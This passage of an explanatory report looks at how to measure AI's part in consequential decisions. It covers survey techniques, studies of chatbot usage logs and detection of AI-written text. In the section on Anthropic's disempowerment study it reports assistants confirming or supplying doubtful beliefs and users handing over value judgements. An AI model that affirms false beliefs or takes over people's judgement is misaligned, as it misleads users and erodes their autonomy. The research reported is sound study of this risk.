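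The 30-point gap between the AI use students report for themselves and the use they estimate for their peers could mean that they hide 20 points of their own use and overestimate their peers' by 10, or that they hide nothing and overestimate by 30. The survey alone can't separate these cases, so it would be wrong to add 30 points to the use reported in every workplace survey.

Students also face different incentives from employees. In an interview for Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, the host suggested that people might over-report their AI use where employers want them to use it, and Imas agreed that context matters. Executives have the strongest reason to exaggerate, because they worry about looking out of date. Charter reports that half of chief executives fear for their jobs if they don't get their AI strategy right this year. Junior analysts may instead understate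 their use because they worry about looking replaceable. Some of the difference by rank in Charter's own survey could therefore come from what people are willing to admit. Finding out how much would require a method that removes the incentive to overstate or understate AI use.

### Two ways to ask without a confession

Social scientists face this problem when they ask about drugs, tax or prejudice. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) describes the wish to look good as a pervasive threat to survey and experimental data. List experiments and randomised response reduce this bias by hiding each person's true answer while still letting researchers estimate the figure for the group.

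In a **list experiment**, respondents report how many statements on a list are true of them without revealing which. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many managers followed an AI assistant's advice on a staffing decision last month without checking it. The researcher splits 2,000 managers at random into two groups of 1,000. The first group sees four harmless statements:

- I interviewed a job candidate.
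- I worked on a Sunday.
- I turned down a request for leave.
- I travelled abroad for work.

The second group sees the same four plus "I followed an AI assistant's advice on a staffing decision without checking it." Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any difference in their counts should come from the extra statement. If *p* is the fraction of managers for whom it is true, the estimate is

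*p* = average count with five statements − average count with four statements

If the averages are 2.05 and 1.80, *p* is 0.25, or 25%. No individual manager has admitted anything, because an answer of "two" could refer to any two of the statements.

The harmless statements make the estimate less precise because they add random variation. If the counts in each group have a standard deviation of 0.9, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 33%. If another 1,000 managers answer the sensitive question directly and 15% say yes, the best estimate of concealment is 10 points, with a range of roughly 2 to 18. Halving the margin on the list estimate would take four times as many people.

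The method also assumes that the fifth statement doesn't change how people answer the other four, and that they count honestly. A manager for whom all five are true would reveal that the fifth is true by answering "five", and may say "four" instead. Researchers therefore choose harmless statements for the other four that are unlikely to all apply to the same person.

**Randomised response** hides the truth behind a dice roll. Each manager rolls a die where nobody else can see it. Those who roll a one must say yes, whatever the truth. Those who roll a six must say no. Everyone else answers the sensitive question truthfully. One sixth of the sample therefore says yes because of the die, and four sixths give real answers, so

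fraction saying yes = 1/6 + (4/6) × *p*

and rearranging gives

*p* = (fraction saying yes − 1/6) / (4/6)

If 30% of 1,000 managers say yes, *p* is (0.300 − 0.167) / 0.667, or 20%. The margin of error is about 4 points, which is half that of the list experiment, even though this survey uses half as many people.

The protection is only partial. In this example, 56% of the managers who say yes followed the advice unchecked, compared with 20% of all managers. A suspicious manager may notice that a yes looks bad, and one who didn't follow the advice unchecked may refuse to say yes after rolling a one. If one in ten of those who roll a one says no instead, the estimate drops from 20% to 17.5%. Managers also need to understand the rules and believe that nobody can see the roll, which is harder to believe when the die is on a screen that their employer controls.

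Both methods should reduce boasting as well as concealment, since an executive gains no credit from a number or a yes that doesn't reveal whether they used AI. Neither method helps when respondents don't know that AI was used, as with the chief constable in the Birmingham case. A deputy who saw the draft being made might have given the right answer, which is a reason to survey the people who prepare decisions as well as those who sign them.

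### Three questions that would measure the share better

Most of the surveys above count people, but the AI decision share is a fraction of decisions. A better questionnaire could start with this question: *What was the last decision you made at work that affected someone's pay, job, money, health or rights, and did you or anyone who helped prepare it use an AI assistant?* Respondents would find a recent, specific decision easier to remember than a habit and harder to exaggerate.

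The answers need weighting, because some people make far more decisions than others. Suppose 80 managers make two such decisions a month and used AI in 10% of their latest ones, while 20 managers make 30 a month and used it in 40%. A plain average over the 100 managers gives 16%, but weighting by the 760 decisions they make each month gives 34%. Researchers must therefore also ask how many such decisions each person makes. Major decisions need a separate version of the question.

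The second question is about influence: *Which option were you leaning towards before you saw the assistant's answer, what did it recommend, and what did you decide?* In a hypothetical 100 decisions where the assistant made a recommendation, 60 people already leaned the same way. Another 25 leaned the other way, and 10 of them switched. The other 15 had no view, and 12 of them followed the recommendation. AI therefore probably settled at least 22 decisions, made by the 10 who switched and the 12 who followed the recommendation without a prior view. Some of the 60 might also have switched if the assistant had disagreed. If they would have done so at the same rate as the 25, that adds another 24 decisions, for a total of 46.

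A range of 22% to 46% is wide, but it is far more informative than the share of people who "use AI to make decisions". Its main weakness is that it relies on memory, and people who have adopted a recommendation may come to believe they favoured it all along. Experiments avoid this by recording people's initial views before showing them the advice.

The third question tests for rubber-stamping: *Of the recommendations an assistant has given you on decisions like this in the past month, how many did you reject, and why did you reject the last one?* Asking people whether they check AI output invites a flattering answer. The 81% of executives who say they usually check it may be an example. A specific rejection with a reason is harder to invent, and in the humanities grants case the government could not provide one.

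A manager who reports never rejecting an AI assistant's recommendations may simply have had good advice, so the answer is easier to interpret if someone has measured how often the assistant is wrong. Suppose it is wrong in 5% of such cases and a manager has accepted 40 recommendations in a row. The chance that all 40 were right is about 13%, so the manager has probably approved at least one mistake.

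People may now use a language model to answer open-ended questions like these. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) found that 34% of participants from a popular online research platform said they had used one to help answer open-ended survey questions. A researcher who asks a manager how they reached a decision may therefore get an account that ChatGPT wrote, so asking by phone would be safer.

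## What do chatbot usage records show about delegated judgement?

AI companies have published several studies of their chatbot usage records since late 2024. These records don't depend on what people remember or admit. The studies show that people often use assistants for advice and decisions at work but rarely hand over their judgement entirely. However, none of the studies can link a reply to the refusal letter, dismissal or contract it may have contributed to, so none gives the share of decisions that AI effectively makes.

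### How to study conversations without reading them

People tell AI assistants about their illnesses, lawsuits and unannounced products, so AI companies have good reason not to let staff browse the conversations. There are also far too many to read. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, has AI models read them instead and shows its analysts only summaries of large groups. In *Clio* (2024), Tamkin, McCain and colleagues describe how the system of that name works. Suppose a housing officer asks Claude whether to refuse a family emergency accommodation:

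1. A model reads the conversation and notes a few attributes, such as its language and topic, leaving out private details. The topic might become "advice on an application for emergency housing".
2. Software turns each topic into a string of numbers, with similar numbers for similar topics, and uses these to sort the conversations into clusters.
3. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of a cutoff.
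4. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining cluster. Another check removes any cluster whose summary still contains private information.
5. Clio arranges the clusters from broad to narrow, so that an analyst can start at "writing assistance" and work down.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew. It put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analyzing 100,000 conversations costs only about $49.

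Clio's privacy rules hide some consequential uses. Clio treats anything that identifies a small organisation as private, so it might show that thousands of people ask about housing applications but not that one council refuses families on Claude's advice. A use confined to two or three officials, like the sorting of humanities grants in Washington, would probably fall below the minimum size for inclusion in the summaries.

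### How often do people hand over their judgement?

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to study about 1.5 million conversations on consumer Claude accounts from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations with **disempowerment potential**, meaning those that could lead a person to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really theirs, or act against their own values.

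One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out conversations where the issue hardly arises, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of three scales. On the scale for actions, someone who asks "should I send this now?" but makes up their own mind counts as mild. Moderate usually means handing over significant decisions at least three times in a conversation, and severe means doing so across many parts of life. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

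| Kind of potential | What the conversation involves | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant confirms or supplies doubtful beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user lets the assistant judge right and wrong | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over value-laden decisions or actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

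The main finding is that severe cases of each kind occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. That is reassuring if the concern is people who can no longer run their lives without Claude, but a manager who asks Claude which of two employees to dismiss, and then follows its answer, would not come close to counting as severe. The moderate level for actions is more relevant to decisions like this. It includes users who delegate "formal professional work products (e.g., emails, reports, presentations)" to the assistant "in cases where those products are value-laden", such as a report that depends on an ethical or political judgement. A memo on whom to lay off would fit if Claude wrote it and the manager barely edited it.

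Not all of the 1 in 113 conversations produce such a memo, because the same level also covers someone who keeps asking whether to text a partner. Personal relationships were the most common subject of the moderate and severe cases, ahead of careers.

The scale can also miss routine decisions with serious effects. Whether a family's income is below a limit is not a value-laden question, so an exchange might score "none" even if the officer pasted in Claude's wrong answer and the family lost its housing. The yes-or-no prompt in the humanities grants case might also have scored "none", because it looks like a factual query.

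The average also depends heavily on who uses Claude. About 40% of the conversations involve software development, where the rate is near zero. About 3% of conversations about law and government reached at least the moderate level on one of the three scales, compared with about 1.2% for business and finance and 8% or more for relationships and lifestyle. However, these are consumer accounts, so the legal conversations must include many tenants and divorcing couples as well as officials.

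The ratings are fairly rough. More than 95% fell within one level of a human's rating, which is a loose standard on a scale with only four levels. Out of 10,000 conversations, about 213 were rated mild for action distortion and 88 were rated moderate. If human raters had rated a tenth of the mild conversations as moderate, the moderate group would have been about a quarter larger.

### Why potential is not an outcome

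Sharma and colleagues measured potential because a transcript rarely shows what the person values or did next. They also looked for signs that users had acted against their own values and found them in 0.018% of conversations, or about one for every 50 conversations with moderate or severe potential for action distortion. Typically, the user had sent a message that Claude drafted, then come back to say they regretted it.

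This figure is probably too low, since few people return to the same conversation to complain. It also measures reported regret rather than how often AI effectively makes the decision. A manager who follows Claude's recommendation and stays happy with it reports no regret, but the recommendation may still have determined who lost their job, even if the decision was a good one.

Between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate and severe potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The data come from a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, because Anthropic doesn't keep ordinary conversations long enough to study a trend. The rise could partly reflect changes in who gives ratings and why. For example, as Claude made fewer basic mistakes, users would have complained about them less, and other conversations would have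 made up more of the sample. A shift towards riskier topics can't explain the whole rise, because the rates also increased within those topics. There was probably some real increase, but its size is unknown.

On each of the three scales, users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. Approval was below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values on the assistant's advice or value judgements, but this finding is nearly circular because regret is one of the main signs of such cases.

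High approval could make disempowering replies more common if companies train models to produce whatever users like. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, which scores possible replies during training. On 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, picking the highest-scoring replies did not much change how common disempowering ones were. This kind of training may therefore have little effect, in either direction, on whether people delegate their judgement.

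### Asking, doing and deciding

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) studied a representative sample of conversations on consumer ChatGPT accounts. They concluded that ChatGPT provides economic value through decision support, especially in knowledge-intensive jobs. They sorted messages into asking (the user wants information or advice), doing (the user wants work produced, such as a draft) and expressing (the user wants neither). Asking made up 49% of messages, doing 40% and expressing 11%, according to a United Nations University summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Among work messages, doing made up 56%.

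Asking a chatbot for advice can easily delegate more of a decision than having it do a task. "Which of these three contractors should we hire?" is asking, and the reply may settle the contract. "Write a polite rejection to the other two" is doing, but it comes after the choice has been made. Much of the doing is also light work. According to Harvard's summary of the study, writing made up 40% of work messages, and about two-thirds of these asked ChatGPT to modify existing text. UNU reports that asking was growing fastest and got the highest quality ratings.

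OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work as outside it. This finding compares use in two settings, so it doesn't show that people delegate more at work than they used to, even though the title suggests a trend.

Work also makes up a shrinking share of the consumer data. Non-work messages grew from 53% to more than 70% of consumer use by July 2025, and Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the work share declined steadily from July 2024 through December 2025. Staff may simply have moved to accounts their employers pay for. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes those accounts and states that it therefore probably underrepresents business use.

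*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) fills some of that gap with records from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations. Its output grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. The researchers linked more than 17 million messages to job titles at 1,764 organisations that had been using the product for six months. At the average organisation, managers and directors made up about 24% of weekly users and executives about 10%, so at least a third of users held jobs in which people routinely sign decisions.

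These senior users sent fewer messages than their colleagues, while early-career workers sent eight or nine more a week than the average user at the same organisation. This would fit with junior staff preparing papers with ChatGPT and their bosses signing them, although the logs don't show who signed what. A low message count, like low hours of use, doesn't necessarily mean few decisions, and the researchers caution that message counts don't fully capture economic importance.

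Microsoft's records come closest to identifying decisions. In *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 105,000 conversations from February 2026 on Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which people use almost entirely for work. They classified users' goals using O\*NET, a US government catalogue of work activities. "Making Decisions and Solving Problems" was one of the most common goals. Together with "Getting Information", it accounted for more than a quarter of users' goals, compared with 6% of work in the labour market as a whole.

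The category combines decisions with problems, so choosing a supplier and working out why a spreadsheet won't load could both fall into it. In the finer categories, editing documents made up 22% of users' goals, while evaluating staff and recruiting or hiring each made up less than half a percent.

A low share of messages about personnel decisions is consistent with the surveys in which most managers who use AI said they had used it for promotions or dismissals. A manager might send Copilot 2,000 messages a year, of which 10 are about whom to promote. Those 10 would be only 0.5% of the messages, but they could cover every promotion the manager decides.

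The volume of text is even less informative. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that its agent Codex, which carries out longer tasks such as programming, produced 64% of the combined output of Codex and ChatGPT in its enterprise data for June 2026, measured in tokens (short pieces of text). An agent can write thousands of lines of code without affecting anyone's rights or money, while the "Yes" that was enough to cancel a humanities grant is about one token long. The growth in users is more interesting. Since February, the number of weekly enterprise users of Codex had risen 108-fold in legal work and 41-fold in recruiting, both fields full of consequential decisions, though presumably from tiny starting points.

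### What employers' own logs add

Some employers keep separate records. Browser-monitoring software can log which AI sites staff visit. Data-loss prevention software, which companies install to stop confidential material from leaking, can log when someone pastes text into one of those sites. On a company laptop, these logs can include activity on personal accounts that the employer never approved, but they don't cover private phones.

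Most published figures from these logs come from security vendors, who sell the software and benefit when the problem looks alarming. The logs are meant to catch company text sent to chatbots, so they tend to focus on that text rather than the chatbots' answers, which are the important part for studying decisions.

Logging what people paste into and out of a chatbot would help to measure delegated judgement, but only up to a point. If a planning officer pastes a permit application into ChatGPT at 10:02 and pastes 600 characters of the reply into the case file at 10:09, this unusually good evidence establishes that ChatGPT supplied some of the words. But the log would be the same whether the officer had settled on refusal at 9:30 and wanted help with the phrasing or had no view until the reply arrived. If the officer instead read the word "refuse", closed the window and typed the decision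 from scratch, the log would contain no second paste, even though ChatGPT might have determined the outcome.

### From one in a thousand to a very large number

People use chatbots so much that even a rare pattern of use can occur many times a day. *How Do 700 Million People Use ChatGPT?*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, reports that ChatGPT users sent over 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. OpenAI now counts more than 1 billion users, who at the same rate would send about 3.7 billion messages a day. If a conversation averages ten messages, which is a guess, that makes 370 million conversations a day. A pattern that occurs in 1 in 1,000 of them would occur 370,000 times a day, or 135 million times a year.

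Now suppose the pattern is that a user hands over their judgement. To get from 370,000 conversations to a number of effective AI decisions takes several more steps:

- If 30% of them are about work, roughly as for consumer ChatGPT messages in general, 111,000 remain.
- If half of those concern a consequential decision, about 55,000 remain.
- If a different answer would have changed the decision in 40% of those, about 22,000 remain.

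The last two percentages are invented, because no usage record contains them. The result is also only a count. Turning it into a share would require dividing it by the number of consequential decisions people make each day, which nobody knows. The share would be 0.22% if people make 10 million such decisions a day and 0.0022% if they make a billion.

The count could also be much too low. Claude's users may delegate less than ChatGPT's. A classifier that looks for surrendered judgement will miss cases where a chatbot gives the wrong income limit and a family is turned away because of it. One conversation can also settle hundreds of decisions, for example if an official pastes in a stack of applications and asks for a shortlist.

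## How is AI-written text detected in a body of documents?

Usage records end with the chatbot's reply, but researchers can also look for signs of AI writing in the rulings, notices and statements that institutions publish. These signs work well for estimating how common AI-written text is in a large collection, but much less well for identifying who wrote a particular document.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of the harder task, judging a single text. In October 2026, days after awarding the Caine Prize for African Writing, its organisers put the winning story under review because a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The writer denies using AI, and the organisers had not reached a conclusion when the paper came out. A mistake about one story can ruin a career, but a researcher estimating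 what share of 10,000 stories came from AI can tolerate many mistakes, as long as their rate is known and can be subtracted.

A single word is enough to show the difference. Suppose "meticulous" appears in 1% of human-written documents and 10% of AI-written ones, and a researcher finds it in 2.8% of a collection. If α is the fraction of the collection that AI wrote, then

0.028 = (1 − α) × 0.01 + α × 0.10

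and so α = 0.018 / 0.09, or 20%. With 10,000 documents the margin of error is under four points. But the word says little about any one document. AI wrote only 71% of the documents that contain it, so accusing their authors would be wrong more than a quarter of the time, and 90% of the AI-written documents don't contain it at all.

### Estimating the share directly

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, applied this reasoning to nearly every adjective in the peer reviews of several AI conferences:

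1. They treated reviews from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as human-written, and had a model write reviews under the same instructions.
2. They measured how often each adjective appears in the two sets. From this they calculated P(x), the probability that a human-written sentence would contain exactly the adjectives found in sentence x, and Q(x), the same probability for an AI-written sentence.
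3. They chose the α that maximises Σ log[(1−α)P(x) + αQ(x)], summed over all the sentences in the reviews they wanted to study. This is the share of AI text that makes the wording they found most probable.

For one word that appears in 28 of 1,000 documents, the sum is 28 log(0.01 + 0.09α) + 972 log(0.99 − 0.09α). It peaks at α = 0.2, the same answer as before. Using many words makes the estimate more precise.

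On test mixtures with a known share of AI text, the method's estimates were off by less than 1.8 percentage points. Liang and colleagues compared it with detectors that judged texts one at a time, and the best of those was off by 6.2 points, though detectors have improved a lot since. The estimate barely changed when ChatGPT had only corrected typos and grammar. But the method counted a review as AI text when a model had expanded the reviewer's own bullet points, even though the opinions were the reviewer's.

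A follow-up paper, *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), found that the method slightly overestimated the share of AI-written text in test mixtures where that share was known. When 10% of the text was AI-written, it estimated about 12% for consumer complaints and 13% for press releases. The paper still calls its results a lower bound, because the method misses AI text that people have edited heavily or that imitates human writing very well. The test mixtures contained no such text, so the method could still underestimate AI use in real documents.

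Word frequencies also go out of date. In the example above, suppose human writers pick up "meticulous" from reading AI text and start using it in 1.5% of their documents. A researcher who still assumes 1% would estimate α at 24% instead of 20%. If people instead switch to a new model that uses the word in only 5% of its documents, the estimate drops to 9%, although AI still writes a fifth of the collection.

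### Scoring one document at a time

A trained classifier gives each document a score, and the researcher counts how many pass a threshold. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, used one simple enough to check by hand. It adds up a weight for every word and two-word phrase it recognises, plus a constant, and labels the text AI-written if the total is zero or more. Each weight starts at

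(count in AI texts − count in human texts) / (count in AI texts + count in human texts)

so a word that occurs 90 times in the AI texts and 10 times in the human ones starts at 0.8. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce errors.

For the British version, Suvanto and colleagues took 1,400 parliamentary statements from 2014 to 2020, had Google's Gemini summarise each one, then had Gemini or OpenAI's GPT-5 mini write a full statement from the summary. This imitates an aide who gives a chatbot a few key points. One AI-written passage scored 13.6. Replacing "United Kingdom" with "UK", the form human authors prefer, lowered the score to 8.8, still well above the threshold. Longer texts are easier to classify because the score draws on more words.

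Pangram, a commercial detector, is a much larger classifier, and nobody can list the reasons for its labels in this way. It splits a document into segments, scores each one, and labels the document as human, AI or something in between. Atkinson and O'Bryan, whose study of government documents Pangram partly funded, cite independent evaluations, including Jabarian and Imas's *Artificial writing and automated detection* (2025), that found it to be the strongest commercial detector available.

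In newer tests, Pangram almost never flags human writing, but the amount of AI writing it misses varies widely from test to test. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) was a small check on abstracts, Wikipedia pages, Reddit posts and news. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) pooled 24 public collections. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) had 23 models rewrite published scientific abstracts. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram on web pages from before 2022 and on AI texts in languages other than English.

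| Test of Pangram | Human texts flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Desai and colleagues | 0 of 9,687 | 3% of fully AI-written texts |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 1 of 5,000 | 6.5% to 79.8% of rewrites, depending on the model |
| Visokay and colleagues | 2 of 20,100 | 29% of non-English texts |

The 3% comes from texts that a model had composed from scratch. Nakajima and Mizuno's models instead reduced a human abstract to its key points and expanded them again, so the content was human and the texts were short. They also tested an older version of Pangram, which the company retired in September 2026. Still, an official who turns notes into a memo with ChatGPT is doing something closer to the rewriting test, so for institutional documents it seems unwise to assume that Pangram catches 97%. (One of the authors on the Desai paper also works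 at Pangram.)

Researchers no longer depend on a single company to detect AI-written text. Desai and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model given only a plain prompt, also caught 97% of fully AI-written texts and flagged one of the 9,687 human ones. A second detector is a useful check because the choice of detector can change the result considerably. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), GPTZero, a rival product, labelled 108 of 500 articles as human after Pangram had labelled them AI-written.

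### Recording the origin when the text is made

A model's owner can add a statistical pattern, called a **watermark**, to its output so that detectors don't have to guess from style. In one design that Liang and colleagues describe, software uses the preceding words to sort the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list, and nudges the model towards green words. If the lists are equal in size, a human would pick green words about half the time. Chance alone would produce at least 140 green words in a 200-word text only about once in 100 million texts, so a text with that many is extremely unlikely to be human.

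A watermark can reveal AI-written text only if the model's owner adds it and someone has the means to check for it. A ministry's staff may use several models, some without watermarks, so the absence of a watermark is weak evidence that they wrote a text themselves. Rewriting the text by hand also weakens the watermark.

Version histories, which many word processors keep automatically, can help identify AI-written text whichever model produced it. If 600 words appear in a draft in a single second, someone pasted them, though perhaps from an old email. The history also shows what happened next, which no detector can determine from the text. An officer might paste in a letter of refusal and send it a minute later, or spend an hour revising it and change the outcome. An employer can check this history, but outsiders normally get only the finished document.

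### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

The share of documents that a detector flags (the detection rate) is not the share that AI wrote. It includes some human texts flagged by mistake and leaves out the AI texts that the detector missed:

detection rate = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

Sensitivity is the fraction of AI-written texts that the detector catches. Rearranging gives

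true share = (detection rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Suvanto and colleagues found at least one flagged paragraph in 15.45% of British parliamentary statements from the first four months of 2026. The same classifier flagged 2.35% of the statements from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so 2.35% serves as the false positive rate. If the classifier catches 90% of the statements that contain AI-written paragraphs, the true share is

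(0.1545 − 0.0235) / (0.90 − 0.0235) = 15%

If it catches only half of them, the true share is

(0.1545 − 0.0235) / (0.50 − 0.0235) = 27%

Nobody knows which sensitivity is right. The classifier's published accuracy implies that it caught about 97% of AI-written paragraphs in testing, but the same two models wrote both those paragraphs and its AI training texts. Ministers' staff may use other models and edit the results. Suvanto and colleagues also did not label paragraphs that scored close to the threshold, which reduces false alarms but misses some AI text. Given how many rewrites Pangram missed in Nakajima and Mizuno's test, a sensitivity of 50% is plausible.

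The 2021 baseline makes the estimate of the false positive rate more reliable. Statements from 2021 almost certainly contain no AI text, and they have the same format, similar subjects and many of the same authors as those from 2026. Testing a detector on unrelated human writing can give a badly misleading rate. Visokay and colleagues set an open version of Pangram to flag 1% of human texts in standard test collections. On web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The errors clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates caused them.

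The baseline matters most when AI text is rare. In 2023 the British classifier flagged 4.44% of statements. With a sensitivity of 90%, the corrected share is 2.4%, so more than half of the flags were false alarms.

One year of data can be an unreliable baseline, though. The classifier flagged 3.51% of statements in 2022, even though ChatGPT was not released until 30 November of that year. The difference from 2021 is about nine statements and could easily be chance. Using the 2022 rate instead would lower the first estimate for 2026 from 15% to 14%.

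Documents from before ChatGPT can't be used to measure a detector's sensitivity, the share of AI text it catches, because they contain no AI text. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) could check false positives on such essays, but could not measure misses because it was not known which later applicants had really used AI. Sensitivity is usually measured instead on AI texts made for testing, which must be texts the detector was not trained on. When Visokay and colleagues dropped the test texts related to the open detector's training data, its measured sensitivity on English fell from 90% to 72.5%. Keeping them would have made the estimated share of AI text about a fifth too low.

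### Where detection is weakest

Short texts give a detector little evidence. Suvanto and colleagues ignored paragraphs of fewer than 30 words, and they could not classify any paragraph in about 4% of the British statements. This is a problem for studying decisions, because the decision itself is often the shortest part of a document, and no detector could tell whether a person or an AI wrote a phrase like "Application refused".

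Detectors also do worse outside English. The open detector that Visokay and colleagues used caught only 36% of AI-written texts in other languages, and Pangram's commercial version caught 71%. The tests covered only a few languages, and more than half of the non-English pages in the sample were in languages that were not tested. An apparent difference in AI use between countries could therefore come from differences in detection.

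Nakajima and Mizuno cite earlier research that found detectors more likely to flag the human writing of non-native English speakers. This bias is a serious injustice if a university punishes individual students because a detector flagged their work. It distorts an estimate of the share of AI-written text less, because a baseline from the same institution already includes its non-native writers. But if their number grows, the estimate will rise even if nobody uses AI.

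Detectors can fail suddenly when a new model comes out. Nakajima and Mizuno trained detectors on one company's earlier models and tested them on its next one. In 18 of 20 cases the detector still caught more than 85% of rewrites, but it caught only 27% of those by GPT-5 and 4% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a model from Meta. Running a separate detector for each of the 23 models solved that problem, but together the detectors also flagged 12% of human abstracts. A falling detection rate may therefore mean only that people have switched models. Researchers should re-measure sensitivity after each major release, and should include older models because people keep using them.

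People who are determined to avoid detection can often do so.

It is unclear how a detector should label human writing that AI has lightly edited. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested detectors on human abstracts with light AI edits. Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of them, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. These flags would be correct in a count of texts written or edited with AI, but false positives in a count of decisions that AI has made.

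### Wording and substance

Because these detectors respond to wording, they can flag a human's decision when AI only polished the text, and miss an AI's choice when an official wrote it up in their own words.

In *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026), models wrote documents from detailed human outlines, with instructions to add nothing, and Pangram flagged 92% of them as AI-written. When people wrote 50 short stories in their own words from AI outlines, it flagged 8%. Pangram is designed to detect AI wording, so these results are appropriate, but they are almost the reverse of what someone studying the source of the ideas would need.

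IdeaLens is designed to detect AI-generated ideas rather than AI-generated wording. A model reduces each document to an outline of its points, and IdeaLens classifies the outline without the original wording. Rajendhran and colleagues trained it on a million web documents with Pangram's labels, assuming that the words and ideas of most documents have the same source. It flagged the ideas as AI-generated in only 7% of the documents that models wrote from full human outlines, and in 68% of the stories that people wrote from AI outlines.

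Some general-purpose models can now do this too. Desai and colleagues asked models to judge ideas and prose separately. When people had written stories from AI ideas, Claude Fable 5.2 identified the ideas as AI-generated in 98% of cases, but Gemini 4 Argon in 30%.

In August 2026 Pangram flagged a *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-generated. "Of course I used AI," Druckenmiller replied. The paper's opinion editor, Paul Gigot, defended the piece as Druckenmiller's genuine opinion. IdeaLens estimated a 98% probability that the ideas came from AI. Gigot could still be right, because Druckenmiller could have held the opinion for years and let a model choose the arguments for it.

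The same problem would arise with decisions. IdeaLens might correctly flag the reasons in a refusal letter as AI-generated even though the officer had already decided to refuse. It might also find only human ideas in a letter when an AI assistant had made the decision.

Even a perfect detector of AI wording could therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate the share of decisions that AI made. Suppose a council sends 1,000 decision letters. AI made 50 of the decisions, and officers wrote 25 of those letters themselves. Officers made the other 950 decisions but had AI write 200 of the letters. The detector would flag 225 letters, or 22.5%, although AI made only 5% of the decisions. Now suppose that at another council AI made 300 of 1,000 decisions, officers wrote 250 of those letters themselves, and AI wrote 50 letters for decisions that officers had made. The detector would flag 100 letters,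 or 10%, although AI made 30% of the decisions.

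## How much of what institutions publish comes from AI?

AI text in a press release reveals little about who made the decision it announces. AI text in a referee's report reveals much more, because the report helps decide whether a paper gets published. Researchers have studied far more announcements than evaluations of this kind, mainly because institutions publish their announcements and keep their deliberations private. So far, they have found high rates of AI text in press releases, local news and academic peer review, and rates close to zero in official notices and rules. At one large academic conference, AI wrote about a fifth of the peer reviews.

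### Press releases, complaints and newspapers

The broadest early figures come from Liang and colleagues, whose data end in September 2024. By then AI had written or substantially modified about 24% of the text in corporate press releases distributed through Newswire and 16% in those distributed through PRNewswire. The figure was 18% for complaints to the US consumer finance regulator and 14% for press releases by United Nations country teams. For job adverts by small firms, the data end in October 2023, when the figure was between 5% and 10%.

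All these figures rose sharply during 2023 and then almost stopped rising. The figure for complaints, for example, rose from 15.3% in August 2023 to only 17.7% a year later. Liang and colleagues suggested that the people inclined to use AI might already have been using it, or that newer models wrote text the study's method could no longer recognise.

Later data from the web suggest that AI writing kept spreading. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) ran an open version of the detector Pangram on 490,000 English-language pages collected since 2021. In July 2026, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship. The share was 35% among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, but Pew found dates on only 10% to 15% of pages, and those may not be typical.

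AI's share of pages on .com sites rose by 0.8 points between the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, by 1.2 points over the next half-year and by 2.7 points over the half-year after that. A snapshot of the web includes old pages, so this share would grow even if AI wrote a constant fraction of new ones, but the growth would be roughly steady. The acceleration suggests that AI is writing a growing fraction of new pages. On .gov sites, AI's share was still about 1% in 2026, or about five of 669 pages. Many of the 669 could be years old, so this is weak evidence about what agencies write now.

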